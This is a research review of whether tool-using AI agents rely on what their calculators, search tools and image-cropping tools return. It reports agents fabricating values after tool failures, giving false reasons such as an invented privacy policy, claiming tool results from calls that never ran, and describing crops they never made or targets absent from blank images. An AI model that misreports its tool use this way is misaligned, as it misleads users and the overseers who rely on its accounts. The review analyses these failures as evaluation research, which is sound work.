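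On school mathematics problems, most of them with distracting sentences added, GPT-4.1-mini got 90.7% right by plain reasoning. Its accuracy fell to 86.8% with the tool-calling style and to 48.8% with the stub, then rose to 76.6% with a real calculator. The three changes add up to the overall difference:

−14.1 = −4.0 − 37.9 + 27.8

So the model did 14.1 points worse with a working calculator than without one. On the original problems, which don't have the distracting sentences, it scored 93.2% without tools and 75.4% with the calculator, so those sentences don't explain the drop. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from different Wikipedia pages, the same comparison showed almost no loss, with 87.1% without tools and 86.4% with them.

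The researchers attribute the 37.9-point drop to the overhead of the tool-calling procedure, but some of it probably comes from the stub. A model that calls the calculator and gets nothing useful back may make errors that a working calculator would prevent. The 14.1-point difference is more reliable evidence that the procedure itself hurts performance, because neither condition in that comparison uses a stub.

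A tester can also easily overestimate a model's need for a tool by looking at stub results alone. GPT-4.1-mini solved 780 cases with the real calculator that it failed with the stub, but it also solved 744 of them (95.4%) by plain reasoning. On HotpotQA, plain reasoning solved a smaller share of such cases, 32 of 57. An agent may need a tool's output to finish a task the way its instructions lay out, even though the same model could solve the task another way.

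In another condition, the calculator returned the correct final answer to the whole problem whatever the model asked it to compute. GPT-4.1-mini still got almost 18% of the problems wrong, while Qwen3-32B got only 6.6% wrong. Some of these errors may reflect reasonable distrust of the calculator, since a model that asked for half of 48 and received 72, the final answer, would have good reason to think something had gone wrong.

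### Withholding the output and leaving the tool

In the matched comparison introduced earlier, *Don't Blindly Trust It* keeps the instructions the same and varies only the tool output. Zhang and colleagues ran the comparison mainly on HotpotQA, giving the agent eight steps in which to search Wikipedia-like pages, look things up within them and answer. They compared the no-feedback condition with a clean one, in which searches worked normally, and a shuffled one, in which searches returned paragraphs from the wrong pages. They also used FEVER, where the task is to judge whether the evidence supports a claim.

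| Test and model | Clean | No feedback | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B (F1) | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4o (F1) | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| FEVER, Qwen2.5-7B (accuracy) | 84.2% | 67.1% | 11.0% |
| FEVER, Llama-3.1-8B (accuracy) | 68.2% | 42.5% | 3.1% |

F1 measures how much the words in the agent's answer overlap with those in the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 100. Working searches raised F1 by 22.5 points for Qwen2.5-7B but only 13.1 for GPT-4o, which could answer more of the questions from memory. Both models did far worse with the wrong paragraphs than with no evidence. Comparing only clean and shuffled results would have shown a drop of 63 points for GPT-4o, which someone could easily have mistaken for the value of its search tool.

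These are old models. The GPT-4o version dates from August 2024, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B were small even for their time. The size of the effects may be quite different in current agents.

The no-feedback score is also an imperfect measure of the prior. Qwen2.5-7B answered 60 of 300 questions correctly in this condition and 73 in a plain prompt without tools, so being in the loop lowered its score. Llama-3.1-8B scored just 2.9 F1 on HotpotQA without feedback. It probably could have answered more questions correctly but often failed to give an answer.

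### Wrong beliefs or no answer?

The low shuffled scores could mean that the agents believed the wrong paragraphs, or that they never settled on an answer. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many runs ended unanswered, but they report that GPT-4o took 7.81 steps on average in the shuffled condition. Runs were limited to eight steps, and a run that stopped early used at most seven, so at least 81% of the runs must have used all eight. Some of these may have produced an answer on the last step, but with so many runs at the limit, it seems likely that GPT-4o scored 2.8 more because it failed to answer than because it believed the wrong paragraphs.

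The FEVER scores suggest something similar. FEVER has three possible verdicts (the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient), so random guessing would get about a third right. The two models got 11.0% and 3.1%. Believing unrelated paragraphs is unlikely to produce scores that low. The agents may have run out of steps or kept reporting that the evidence was insufficient.

If so, the no-feedback condition may score higher because an agent that gets nothing back soon stops searching and answers from memory, while an agent that keeps getting text continues to look for something relevant in it. The cropping agents described earlier also hit their limits on tool calls when testers replaced the returned images. A larger step limit, or an instruction to answer before the steps run out, might narrow the gap in scores between agents given shuffled results and agents given none.

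With the on-topic but unhelpful pages described earlier, Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.5 F1, still well below the 22.3 it scored with no feedback. When only the first search went to a wrong page and later ones worked, it scored 39.1, close to its clean score of 44.8, so it could recover from one bad result if good evidence came later. Replacing the search tool with one that went straight to the right pages raised the clean score to 54.9, but the shuffled score stayed at 4.8, so better searches did not protect the model from bad results. Warning the models that their tools might be unreliable recovered only a few points.

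In the calculator pilot described earlier, Qwen2.5-7B solved only 14 of 100 problems when given false results, and a more likely explanation for this low score is that the model accepted them. The researchers shifted whole-number results by roughly 10%, which is hard to notice without redoing the sum. They also returned the same false result whenever the model repeated a calculation, so rechecking would have confirmed the error. But they didn't count how many final answers followed from the false numbers, so we don't know how often the model adopted them.

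### What agents say when a tool returns no value

An agent without evidence can fall back on prior knowledge for HotpotQA questions, but it has none about a customer's bank balance, so there it should say that the tool failed. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, tested whether models admit such failures. They wrote 1,024 questions about fictional bank accounts, stock levels, flights and medical results, forced the model to call a tool, and made every call return something unusable. In two of the eight types of failure, the tool returned an error. In the other six it reported success, but the value was missing, redacted, garbled, cut off or out of date, or the response had the wrong structure. The main results are for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the 688 questions that the tool could answer according to its description.

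The researchers counted a response as dishonest if it gave a value without a warning, or declined to answer and gave a false reason, such as a nonexistent privacy policy. With a prompt telling the model to base its answer on the tool's value, 14.1% of responses were dishonest, and nearly all of those gave a value. Without that instruction, the rate was 10.2%. With a prompt from CrewAI, a widely available framework for building agents, the rate was 24.7%, although the procedure was somewhat different.

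The type of failure made a much larger difference. When the tool reported an error, none of the 172 responses under the main prompt was dishonest. When it reported success but the value was redacted, 45.3% of responses were dishonest. The rate was 23.3% when the value was garbled and 3.5% when the tool's output was cut off before the value.

The researchers count an answer as a "fabrication" if the model either invents a value or repeats a useless one from the tool. If the tool returned "#Zx!!" as an account balance, both "The current balance is #Zx!!" and an invented balance of $4,182.30 would count. They don't give separate rates for the two. The rates are highest where the tool replaced the answer with something else, so a good part of the total may be models repeating a useless value. An invented balance could do real damage, whereas a customer would notice "#Zx!!" immediately.

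The model could recognise most of these failures when it had to. When Sethi and colleagues required it to write either OK or FAILED before answering, the share of dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.9%.

Missing data is harder to spot when the rest of the output looks normal. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four models multi-step tasks and introduced faults into the tools, which worked with real files and databases. Each task could still be solved another way. Over 2,100 runs, the agents found the right answer 45.6% of the time, honestly failed 37.1% of the time, and stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact 17.3% of the time. The last rate was 38.3% when a tool returned only part of the data and 15.3% when the system denied permission to read it.

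In one case, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 when the true figure was $48,750. It had correctly added up the rows it received. If nothing in the output showed that rows were missing, the agent failed to check the data but hardly invented the total. Agents seldom checked. In 91% of runs with partial or malformed data, they repeated the faulty call at most once.

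Counting only correct answers would have hidden a difference in how two of the models failed. DeepSeek-V4 answered correctly in 67.6% of runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 62.9%, but Haiku stated a wrong value in 19.0% of runs, compared with 5.5% for DeepSeek.

An agent can also report a tool's result when the tool never ran. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) re-scored 33,583 runs by 13 mostly older models and found such reports in up to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model. This happened largely because the program running the agent accepted a tool call and a final answer in the same message, then ended the run without making the call.

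A perturbation test can be misleading if the model rarely makes a tool call that runs. Gurram changed one input in each agent's first tool call, for example asking for the weather in Manchester instead of London, so that the tool returned a correct answer to the wrong question. Across seven models, the error rate rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. Gemini 2.0 Flash showed no effect, because few of its runs included a working call. A tester who looked only at its answers could have concluded that it didn't use its tools' outputs, when in most runs it had never received one.

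## Do models that crop and zoom use the images that come back?

Some models can crop and zoom in on a picture while they answer a question about it. The model writes a tool call with the coordinates of a rectangle, and the tool returns that part of the picture, enlarged, as a new image. OpenAI brought the technique into wide use in 2025 with its o3 and o4-mini models and called it "thinking with images".

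A search can give a model facts it didn't have, but a crop only makes small details easier to read in a picture the model can already see. A model can therefore crop the wrong part of the picture and still answer correctly. For example, if asked the color of a cyclist's helmet, it might crop a shop window and still give the right color because it could make out the helmet in the original picture or because it guessed correctly.

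### Right answers from the wrong crop

Hou and colleagues measured how often this happens with DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, two small open-weight models trained to crop, on the 191 questions in V*. For each correct answer, GPT-4o judged whether any of the model's crops clearly showed something the question mentioned. If the question was about two objects, a crop of either one was enough. Even by this generous rule, only 57% of DeepEyes's correct answers and 43% of Pixel-Reasoner's came with a crop that showed the target.

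GPT-4o may have applied the rule too strictly. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, asked GPT-4o whether each model's crops supported its answer, then had people judge the same crops. GPT-4o accepted 26% of Pixel-Reasoner's crops, while the human reviewers accepted 37%. The gap was smaller for DeepEyes, where GPT-4o accepted 50% and the reviewers accepted 54%.

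The human reviewers also judged whether the crops alone contained enough information to answer the question. DeepEyes's crops were sufficient for 86% of questions about an object's attributes, such as its color, but for only 10% of questions about the relative position of two objects. Its crops cover less than 1% of the picture on average, so they seldom include both objects. DeepEyes still answered 87% of the position questions correctly, probably by using the original picture for most of them.

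Cropping to the target more often doesn't seem to make the answers much more accurate either. Hou and colleagues trained a model, CodeV, with a reward for crops that show the target, and about 80% of its right answers on V* came with such a crop. CodeV's accuracy was 84.8%, the same as DeepEyes's. Thyme, a model that edits pictures by writing code, scored 82.7%, but fewer than one in ten of its right answers came with a crop that showed the target, mostly because it rarely called the tool. In some runs it wrote about a "cropped image" that it had never made.

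### Changing the image that comes back

The model could fail to use a crop that shows the target, so Hou and colleagues also ran a perturbation test on V*. They masked every image the tool returned, replaced it with random noise, replaced it with a crop of the same picture that didn't overlap the requested region, or removed it. They then counted how often the model's reasoning, later tool calls and final answer changed.

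| Model | What changed | Masked | Noise | Random crop | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-Reasoner | Reasoning | 39.7% | 28.7% | 28.3% | 16.8% |
| | Later tool calls | 18.3% | 17.3% | 6.3% | 2.6% |
| | Final answer | 2.1% | 2.1% | 1.0% | 4.2% |
| DeepEyes | Reasoning | 5.8% | 2.6% | 5.2% | 6.3% |
| | Later tool calls | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| | Final answer | 5.2% | 5.8% | 5.2% | 4.7% |
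| CodeV | Reasoning | 85.9% | 90.1% | 82.7% | 79.2% |
| | Later tool calls | 48.9% | 50.8% | 44.5% | 24.1% |
| | Final answer | 9.6% | 8.0% | 8.9% | 8.4% |

In about 97% of runs, DeepEyes reasoned the same way about noise as it had about a real crop, and it almost never tried another crop. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) reports a similar result from a test that stopped each run at the first tool call, returned a plain grey or black image, and checked whether the model then claimed to see the target. DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner claimed to see it in most of these images, while CodeV rarely did. The test covers only what a model writes immediately after the crop, so it can't show whether the crop affected the final answer. But it suggests that when DeepEyes writes that the crop shows a white helmet, the sentence is poor evidence that it used the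 image. Wang and colleagues found that Mini-o3, unlike DeepEyes, tried a new crop when a wrong one came back.

CodeV detected the changes far more often than the other two models, but more than 90% of its answers stayed the same. Hou and colleagues read its runs and found that after a bad crop, CodeV often switched to reasoning in text or simply answered. It still had the original picture, which is enough for most V* questions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model CodeV was built from, gets 75.0% of V* right with no tools. CodeV's 84.8% is only about ten points higher, so even if the changed crops removed that whole gain, most answers would stay the same.

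Hou and colleagues conclude that CodeV relies on its tool outputs. The evidence is strong for its reasoning and later tool calls, but much weaker for its answers. The gap between CodeV's and DeepEyes's answer-change rates is four to eight questions out of 191, depending on the replacement. Some of that gap could be chance, since there is no second clean run for comparison. When the tool returned noise, DeepEyes's answers changed slightly more often than its reasoning did, and some of that difference could also be chance.

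### Misplaced crops and edited text

Liu and colleagues tested whether the final answer depends more on the crops or on the model's written reasoning. In one condition, they kept the text and replaced each crop with a misplaced one, made by shifting and resizing the original rectangle until the new one barely overlapped it. In the other, they kept the crops and had GPT-4o insert one mistake into the text, such as the wrong color or side. In both conditions, the model gave its answer after the change. They used V* and HR-Bench, a set of questions about very high-resolution photographs that comes in 4K and 8K versions.

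| Benchmark and model | Accuracy, nothing changed | Change with misplaced crop | Change with mistake in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| V*, DeepEyes | 89.0% | −1.1 | −13.1 |
| V*, Pixel-Reasoner | 87.4% | −1.6 | −8.2 |
| HR-Bench 4K, DeepEyes | 76.3% | −0.8 | −13.3 |
| HR-Bench 4K, Pixel-Reasoner | 76.1% | −0.1 | −4.5 |
| HR-Bench 8K, DeepEyes | 70.8% | +0.1 | −9.0 |
| HR-Bench 8K, Pixel-Reasoner | 73.7% | −0.6 | −3.2 |

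Every drop in accuracy from a mistake in the text is statistically significant, but none of the changes from a misplaced crop is. For DeepEyes on V*, the significance test implies that the misplaced crop turned four right answers wrong and two wrong answers right, out of 191 questions. So at least on V*, the small changes don't come from large gains and losses cancelling out. Random noise had an equally small effect on V*, as did a mask over just the target.

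The comparison isn't entirely even, though, because we'd expect the planted mistake to do more damage even to a model that relied equally on text and crops. The planted mistake is a conflicting replacement, since GPT-4o had to choose one of the wrong options listed in the question. The misplaced crop is closer to a neutral replacement, since it usually shows something irrelevant. A crop in which the helmet has a different color would be a fairer visual counterpart.

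Keeping the text fixed also makes the answer less likely to change, because the text may already describe what the original crop showed. Wang and colleagues avoided replaying recorded reasoning for this reason. Liu and colleagues call their experiment a diagnostic probe and do not claim strict causal identification. The experiment shows that a misplaced crop rarely changes the answer when the surrounding text is intact, but it does not establish that the model ignores its crops.

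### Replacing every image with a sentence

All of these tests change the images only after training. A model that has learned to expect a crop may do badly with a blank because the blank is unfamiliar, even if it didn't need the crop. In *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels*, Shao, Yang and colleagues (2026) removed this problem by changing the training too. They trained two copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same 65,000 examples of tool use. One copy received the real images. For the other, they replaced every returned image with the words "Image output skipped" in both training and testing. Both copies could still see the original picture.

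| Version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | V* | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| No tool training, answers directly | 80.6% | 73.9% |
| No tool training, uses tools | 62.8% | 60.8% |
| Trained with returned images | 78.5% | 69.8% |
| Trained with the fixed sentence | 78.0% | 71.2% |

The copy that never saw a returned image did as well as the copy that saw them. It was also faster, taking 2.9 seconds per V* question instead of 4.1, mainly because it had fewer images to process. Shao and colleagues trained each copy only once, so the 1.4-point difference in the averages may be due to chance. But if the returned images mattered on these benchmarks, the copy without them should have done clearly worse.

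Shao and colleagues argue that the benefit comes from writing the call. To write one, the model has to say what it is looking for and where, which might focus its attention on the right part of the original picture. As evidence, they trained further copies on 9,500 examples and removed parts of the text. With the full text, the average across three benchmarks was 73.1%. Removing the cropping code lowered it to 66.3%, and removing the reasoning lowered it to 61.8%.

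A fourth copy makes this argument much less convincing. It had only an empty tool call, with neither the reasoning nor the code, yet it averaged 71.6% and beat the copy with the full text on V* and HR-Bench 4K. Shao and colleagues explain that the model learned nothing from the empty calls and fell back on answering directly. That is plausible, but it means that direct answers are about as good as answers with a full tool call on two of the three benchmarks. In the larger table, the original model, answering directly with no tool training, also beat both trained copies. Tool training made the model much better at working inside the tool-calling loop, but it recovered only part of the accuracy the model lost by using the loop.

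In another experiment, they shuffled the crop coordinates among the training examples, so that most pointed to the wrong region. Models trained on these averaged 78.6% on four benchmarks, compared with 78.3% for models trained on the correct coordinates. This is evidence against the idea that the call works by pointing to the right place. If writing coordinates helps at all, it may be because the model has to commit to some region before it continues.

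Shao and colleagues also gave 1,000 of the training questions to Gemini 3 Flash. It answered 73.5% correctly when it had the original picture and 73.1% when it had only the text of the first reasoning step and the cropping code. The text-only score may be this high because the model that wrote the reasoning could see the picture and described the answer. The researchers checked the code for leaked answers and found almost none, but they didn't check the reasoning.

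*With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that others had already trained. It took finished runs by DeepEyesV2, a successor to DeepEyes that writes code to edit pictures and do calculations, deleted either the tool's result or the call that had produced it, and then let the model answer. On ChartQA, a set of questions about charts, the agent scored 88.1% normally, 87.1% without the result and 80.2% without the call. On MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams, the scores were 52.2%, 48.0% and 40.2%. Deleting the call may have lowered scores more because its code contained useful reasoning, such as which numbers to add. Some of the drop may also be confusion, since a result with no call before it is unusual input for the model. With Thyme, neither deletion made much difference.

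The fixed-sentence experiment doesn't cover the most important case, where the model can't answer the question from the original picture. *VisualNeedle*, the benchmark of tiny details described earlier, comes closer to that case, and black crops lowered Gemini 3 Flash's score far more on it than on V*. Shao and colleagues also used only one model, with about seven billion parameters, and one source of training examples. They suggest that returned images could matter more when the evidence is hard to put into words, such as a slight difference between two curves in an architectural drawing, but they haven't tested this.

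### Confirming, repairing, harming and failing

One of Guo and colleagues' examples is a question about what a glove in a street-food photograph is made of. The agent writes and runs code, then answers correctly, but the code only reloads the original picture. A model without tools also answers correctly.

To find out how common such calls are, they ran DeepEyesV2 and Thyme with their usual tools, then again with a prompt that forbids code. They looked only at the questions where the agent had called a tool, and sorted them by whether each run was right. If both were right, the call at best confirmed an answer the agent could give anyway. If both were wrong, the call didn't help. A call repaired the answer if only the run with tools was right, and harmed it if only the run without tools was right.

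| Agent | Confirmed | Failed to help | Repaired | Harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyesV2 | 52.3% | 29.0% | 9.3% | 9.4% |
| Thyme | 71.3% | 20.3% | 4.5% | 4.0% |

Repairs and harms almost exactly cancel out. The tools could really be helping on some questions and hurting on others. The changes could also be mostly noise, since Guo and colleagues didn't use a repeat of the normal run to measure how many answers change by chance.

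The totals cover photographs, text recognition, charts and mathematics. On photographs, where cropping should be most useful, DeepEyesV2's tools repaired 9.0% of answers and harmed 7.2%. Thyme's tools repaired 2.7% and harmed 6.3%, but Thyme called a tool on only about 255 of those questions, so the difference is roughly nine answers. On mathematics, 37.1% of DeepEyesV2's calls failed to help, because the problems were too hard for the model even with tools.

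Two right answers don't prove that the tool confirmed anything, since the agent may not have read the output. So Guo and colleagues also used another model, Qwen3-VL-30B, to label what each output contributed to the run, and people checked 40% of the labels. It labeled the output redundant confirmation in 63.6% of DeepEyesV2's text-recognition runs and 56.6% of its chart runs. On photographs, the most common label was that the output contributed nothing usable (63.7%).

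Some tool outputs supplied new, correct information that the agent appeared to use. But DeepEyesV2 answered 59.7% of those questions correctly without tools, and Thyme answered 79.4%. The calls on the remaining 40% and 21% are the most likely to have made a difference.

Guo and colleagues also report that 93.2% of the problems DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, and 96.0% of those Thyme solved, were solvable without them. These figures may overstate how often the tools were unnecessary. A problem counts as solvable if either the agent without tools or a separately trained text-only model got it right, and two attempts will cover more problems than one. Some of those successes may also be lucky guesses.

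### Does a confirming crop have value as a check?

Someone could object that a crop that only confirms an answer isn't wasted. People often check things they are already fairly sure of, and most checks find nothing wrong. If a model is usually right, most of its crops will confirm its answer even if it examines each one carefully, so a high rate of confirmation isn't evidence against the tool.

In Guo and colleagues' figures, tools corrected a larger share of wrong answers than they spoiled of right ones, as a useful check should. Without tools, DeepEyesV2 was wrong on 38.3% of the questions (29.0% + 9.3%) and right on 61.7%. Tools corrected about a quarter of the wrong answers and spoiled about 15% of the right ones. For Thyme, the shares were 18% and 5%. The gains disappear in the totals because the agents had many more right answers to spoil. However, random variation could produce a similar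 pattern, since a model is probably less consistent on questions it finds hard.

A crop also works as a check only if the model can recognize when the target is missing from it. DeepEyes usually reports seeing the target in a blank image, so its crops can hardly help it catch a mistake. CodeV is more likely to use its crops as checks, because it changed its later tool calls in about half of the runs where masked images or noise came back. When such a model's answer stays the same, it may well have detected the bad crop and gone back to the original image.

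Crops could also help people check the model's work. Liu and colleagues argue that in high-stakes uses people need to be able to inspect the evidence behind an answer, even if better evidence doesn't make the answers more accurate. A crop of the right object lets a reviewer confirm the answer quickly, but it doesn't show that the model used the crop. A reviewer who assumes it did may trust the model too much on the next picture, where the crop could show nothing relevant.

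The most direct way to test whether a model uses crops to check its answer would be to return a crop that contradicts that answer, such as one with the helmet recolored. The crops in these experiments were missing, blank, noisy or misplaced, so they gave the model little reason to think its first answer was wrong.

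## How much does a single tool output contribute to the answer?

When a model crops a picture several times before answering, changing all the crops at once can't show which of them mattered. Wang and colleagues designed their audit of cropping agents to isolate the effect of a single crop. They tested six open models with four to eight billion parameters on five benchmarks: V*, the two versions of HR-Bench, VisualProbe and MME-RealWorld-Lite.

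Their causal graph, described earlier, has three routes to the answer: the picture and question, the content of a crop, and the mere act of calling the tool. In a run with several calls, each call also depends on the crops before it, so a bad crop can mislead the model immediately or lead it to look in the wrong place next. To separate these effects, the researchers removed the tool, replaced every crop during a run, or replaced one crop while holding everything before it fixed.

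### Removing the tool and replacing every crop

In the second of these experiments, every crop came from a random part of the same picture. A run that reached the limit on tool calls without giving an answer counted as wrong. These are the results on V*:

| Model | No tool | Real crops | Random crops | Runs that hit the call limit with random crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% | 0% |
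| Pixel-Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% | 0% |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0% | 86.4% | 38.2% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% | 59.2% |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% | 84.8% |

Having the tool raised accuracy on V* by at most 6.9 points. On other benchmarks, the difference ranged from a loss of 3.7 points (Qwen3-VL-8B on MME-RealWorld-Lite) to a gain of 21.3 (Mini-o3 on VisualProbe). These comparisons use the same trained model with and without the tool, so they don't measure how training changed its answers without the tool. That effect could be large, since *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) attributes most of the improvement from training models to crop to abilities that remain when the tool is off.

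With random crops, DeepEyes scored 0.5 points higher, a difference of one question out of 191, while Mini-o3 scored 64.2 points lower. These results suggest that DeepEyes doesn't use its crops and Mini-o3 depends on them. The conclusion about DeepEyes is probably right, and it fits what Hou and colleagues found when they masked and replaced the same model's crops. Thyme's flat score is weaker evidence, because Thyme made only about one call for every ten questions and most of its runs had no crop to replace.

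Mini-o3's drop is harder to interpret because so many of its runs hit the call limit. Only 20 of 1,528 ordinary runs on V* hit the limit, and all 20 were wrong. With random crops, 84.8% of runs reached it. Mini-o3 often detected that a crop didn't match its request and tried again, but every new crop was random too. So part of the 64.2-point drop could come from runs that ended without an answer, regardless of what the model would have answered.

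### Making the model answer at the limit

To check, Wang and colleagues repeated the random-crop test with a forced answer. When a run reached the limit, they told the model that it had no tools left and had to answer immediately. Accuracy rose from 30.4% to 73.0% for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 38.2% to 69.6% for Qwen3-VL-4B, so most of the original drop for these two models came from missing answers. Mini-o3 improved much less, from 23.6% to 36.6%.

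All three models still scored lower with random crops than with real ones, by 18.1, 16.8 and 51.2 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that the random crops deprived the models of useful visual evidence, though they acknowledge that other reactions may have contributed.

The scores without a tool suggest that lost evidence explains only a small part of the remaining drop. Mini-o3 scores 82.3% with no crops. If random crops only withheld evidence, it should have scored about the same with them, but it scored 36.6%. Random guessing would score 36.0%, according to *V* (2023), which introduced the benchmark. With random crops, the two Qwen models also scored 11 or 12 points lower than they did without a tool. The irrelevant crops must have lowered scores in some other way, perhaps because a long record of failed searches confused the models, or because they had little practice at answering on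 demand.

Mini-o3 is therefore very sensitive to what its tool returns, but real crops raise its V* score by only about five or six points. Treating the 64-point drop as the benefit of the crops would overstate that benefit more than tenfold.

### Measuring one crop

To study one crop, the researchers take a finished run and keep everything up to a chosen tool call, including the call itself. They then add either the real crop or a random one, followed by the marker the model uses to open its final answer, and read the probability the model assigns to each option letter. They rescale these probabilities so that they add up to one, and calculate a probability gap:

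gap = Pr[right option] − Pr[most likely wrong option]

The gap runs from −1, when the model is certain of a wrong option, to +1, when it is certain of the right one. The researchers also take a reading just before the call, so they can calculate how much each crop changed the gap. Visual Evidence Gain is the difference between the two changes:

Visual Evidence Gain = (gap after real crop − gap before call) − (gap after random crop − gap before call)

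The gap before the call cancels, which leaves

Visual Evidence Gain = gap after real crop − gap after random crop

Both readings follow the same tool call. If the act of writing the call makes the model more confident, it should do so in both, and the subtraction removes that effect. A single random crop might be unusually helpful or confusing, so the researchers average over three.

Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a VLM Look?*, used a similar test and published the probabilities for several individual calls. In one, the question is whether a shopping cart is to the left or the right of a dog, and the right answer is left. With two options, the gap follows directly from the probability of "left":

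| Reading | Pr[left] | Pr[right] | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the call | 0.29 | 0.71 | −0.42 |
| After random crops (average of three) | 0.37 | 0.63 | −0.26 |
| After the real crop | 0.85 | 0.15 | +0.70 |

The real crop raised the gap by 1.12 and the random crops raised it by 0.16, so the Visual Evidence Gain is 0.96. The model favored the wrong answer until it was given the real crop, and a crop of something else would not have switched it to the right one.

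The gain can also be negative. In another of their examples, the model is asked which side of a boat a man in green shorts is standing on. It gave the correct side a probability of 0.96 before the call, 0.57 after random crops and 0.18 after the real crop, which showed the boat but not the man. The model decided that no such man existed and answered wrongly. The gap was −0.64 after the real crop and +0.14 after the random ones, so the Visual Evidence Gain was −0.78.

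### What the averages hide

Wang and colleagues report Visual Evidence Gain for three of the models on V*. They call a model saturated when its gap is above 0.95 before a tool call.

| | DeepEyes | Mini-o3 | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Visual Evidence Gain | 0.053 | 0.063 | 0.198 |
| Calls with a gain within 0.01 of zero | 81% | 29% | 56% |
| Calls with a gain beyond 0.1 in either direction | 13% | 34% | 29% |
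| Calls made when already saturated | 37% | 21% | 64% |
| Average gain on unsaturated calls | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.55 |

DeepEyes and Mini-o3 have almost the same average for different reasons. Most of DeepEyes's crops make no difference, while Mini-o3's often help or harm, and the harmful ones offset many of the helpful ones, especially late in a run. Mini-o3's average gain falls from 0.104 on the first call to 0.011 on the fourth and later calls, and about a fifth of those late crops leave the gap more than 0.05 lower than a random crop would.

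More than half of Qwen3-VL-8B's crops contributed almost nothing, but the model probably already had the right answer on most of those calls. On 64% of calls the gap was already above 0.95, so even a perfect crop could raise it by less than 0.05. When the model was less sure, the average gain was 0.55, by far the highest of the three models. Saturation doesn't explain DeepEyes's near-zero gains in the same way, because 73.5% of its unsaturated calls also had a gain near zero.

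A saturated model can still have a large Visual Evidence Gain, because random crops can lower the gap even when the real crop has little room to raise it. In an example from Peng and colleagues, a model has to name the color of a shovel. It gave the right answer a probability of 0.97 both before and after the real crop, but 0.76 after random crops. The difference between the real and random crops is 0.21, although the model would have done just as well without calling the tool.

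Peng and colleagues therefore require a crop to raise the probability of the right answer by more than 0.05 compared with both random crops and answering immediately. On V*, 87.4% of DeepEyes's calls failed at least one of these two tests, compared with 40.7% of Mini-o3's. This agrees with the contrast in the audit, although each rate includes calls the model made when its confidence was already high.

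### Does calling the tool help by itself?

For DeepEyes, making the call seems to matter more than the crop. The gap rose by an average of 0.412 after a real crop and 0.359 after a random one. Wang and colleagues take the rise after random crops as evidence of the shortcut in their graph, in which the call changes the answer regardless of what the tool returns. It would also fit Shao and colleagues' argument that the benefit of cropping comes from writing the call.

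But a simpler explanation may be that DeepEyes does badly before the call only because it hasn't finished working. Taking the reading before the call means interrupting the model when it was about to use a tool and making it answer instead. Peng and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their own comparison with answering immediately. Visual Evidence Gain avoids the problem because both of its readings come after a crop. The other two models show much smaller rises after a random crop, 0.051 for Mini-o3 and 0.001 for Qwen3-VL-8B.

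### Sorting runs into four groups

The researchers next used these measurements to sort whole runs. The rule applies in order, and a run goes into the first group that fits:

1. **No call:** the model never called the tool.
2. **Calling Without Looking:** the gap was above 0.95 before the first call, or no crop in the run had a Visual Evidence Gain of at least 0.01.
3. **Looking Without Planning:** the model kept calling after the gap had passed 0.95, or it hit the call limit.
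4. **Calibrated:** everything else.

They then split the accuracy gain from having the tool among the groups. Each group's contribution is its share of the runs multiplied by the tool's average effect on accuracy for the questions in that group. For Qwen3-VL-8B, 20.9% of runs were Calibrated and the tool raised accuracy on those questions by 36.2 points, so the group contributed 0.209 × 36.2 = 7.6 points. The table gives each group's share of the runs on V*, with its contribution in points in brackets.

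| Model | No call | Calling Without Looking | Looking Without Planning | Calibrated | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 19.4% (0.0) | 72.8% (−0.5) | 0.0% (0.0) | 7.9% (+0.5) | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 13.1% (−0.2) | 58.6% (+2.0) | 4.2% (−0.9) | 24.1% (+3.5) | +4.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.2% (−0.5) | 70.7% (−0.2) | 3.1% (−0.1) | 20.9% (+7.6) | +6.9 |
| Mini-o3 | 10.5% (−0.3) | 34.6% (+1.9) | 9.9% (+0.6) | 45.0% (+3.3) | +5.5 |

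Wang and colleagues conclude that most of the gain comes from a minority of runs, those classed as Calibrated, and that the overall score makes tool use look more broadly effective than it is. They suspect the cause is training that rewards only correct answers, but they didn't test this.

The conclusion is well supported for Qwen3-VL-8B, whose other groups gained nothing. It is much weaker for Mini-o3, where the tool raised accuracy by 7.3 points in the Calibrated group, 5.5 in Calling Without Looking and 5.9 in Looking Without Planning. These gains are nearly the same, so the Calibrated group contributes most mainly because it is the largest. The 5.5-point gain is also odd, since the crops in that group could add little or nothing. It amounts to three or four questions and could be due to chance or the different prompts.

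### Problems with the sorting rule

The name "Calling Without Looking" is misleading for many of the runs in that group. Judging from the published call counts, about 125 of Qwen3-VL-8B's 135 runs are there because the model was already confident in the right answer before its first call, so it may still have looked carefully at every crop. In about 83 of DeepEyes's 139 runs, the model was not yet confident, which makes these runs much better evidence that it didn't use its crops.

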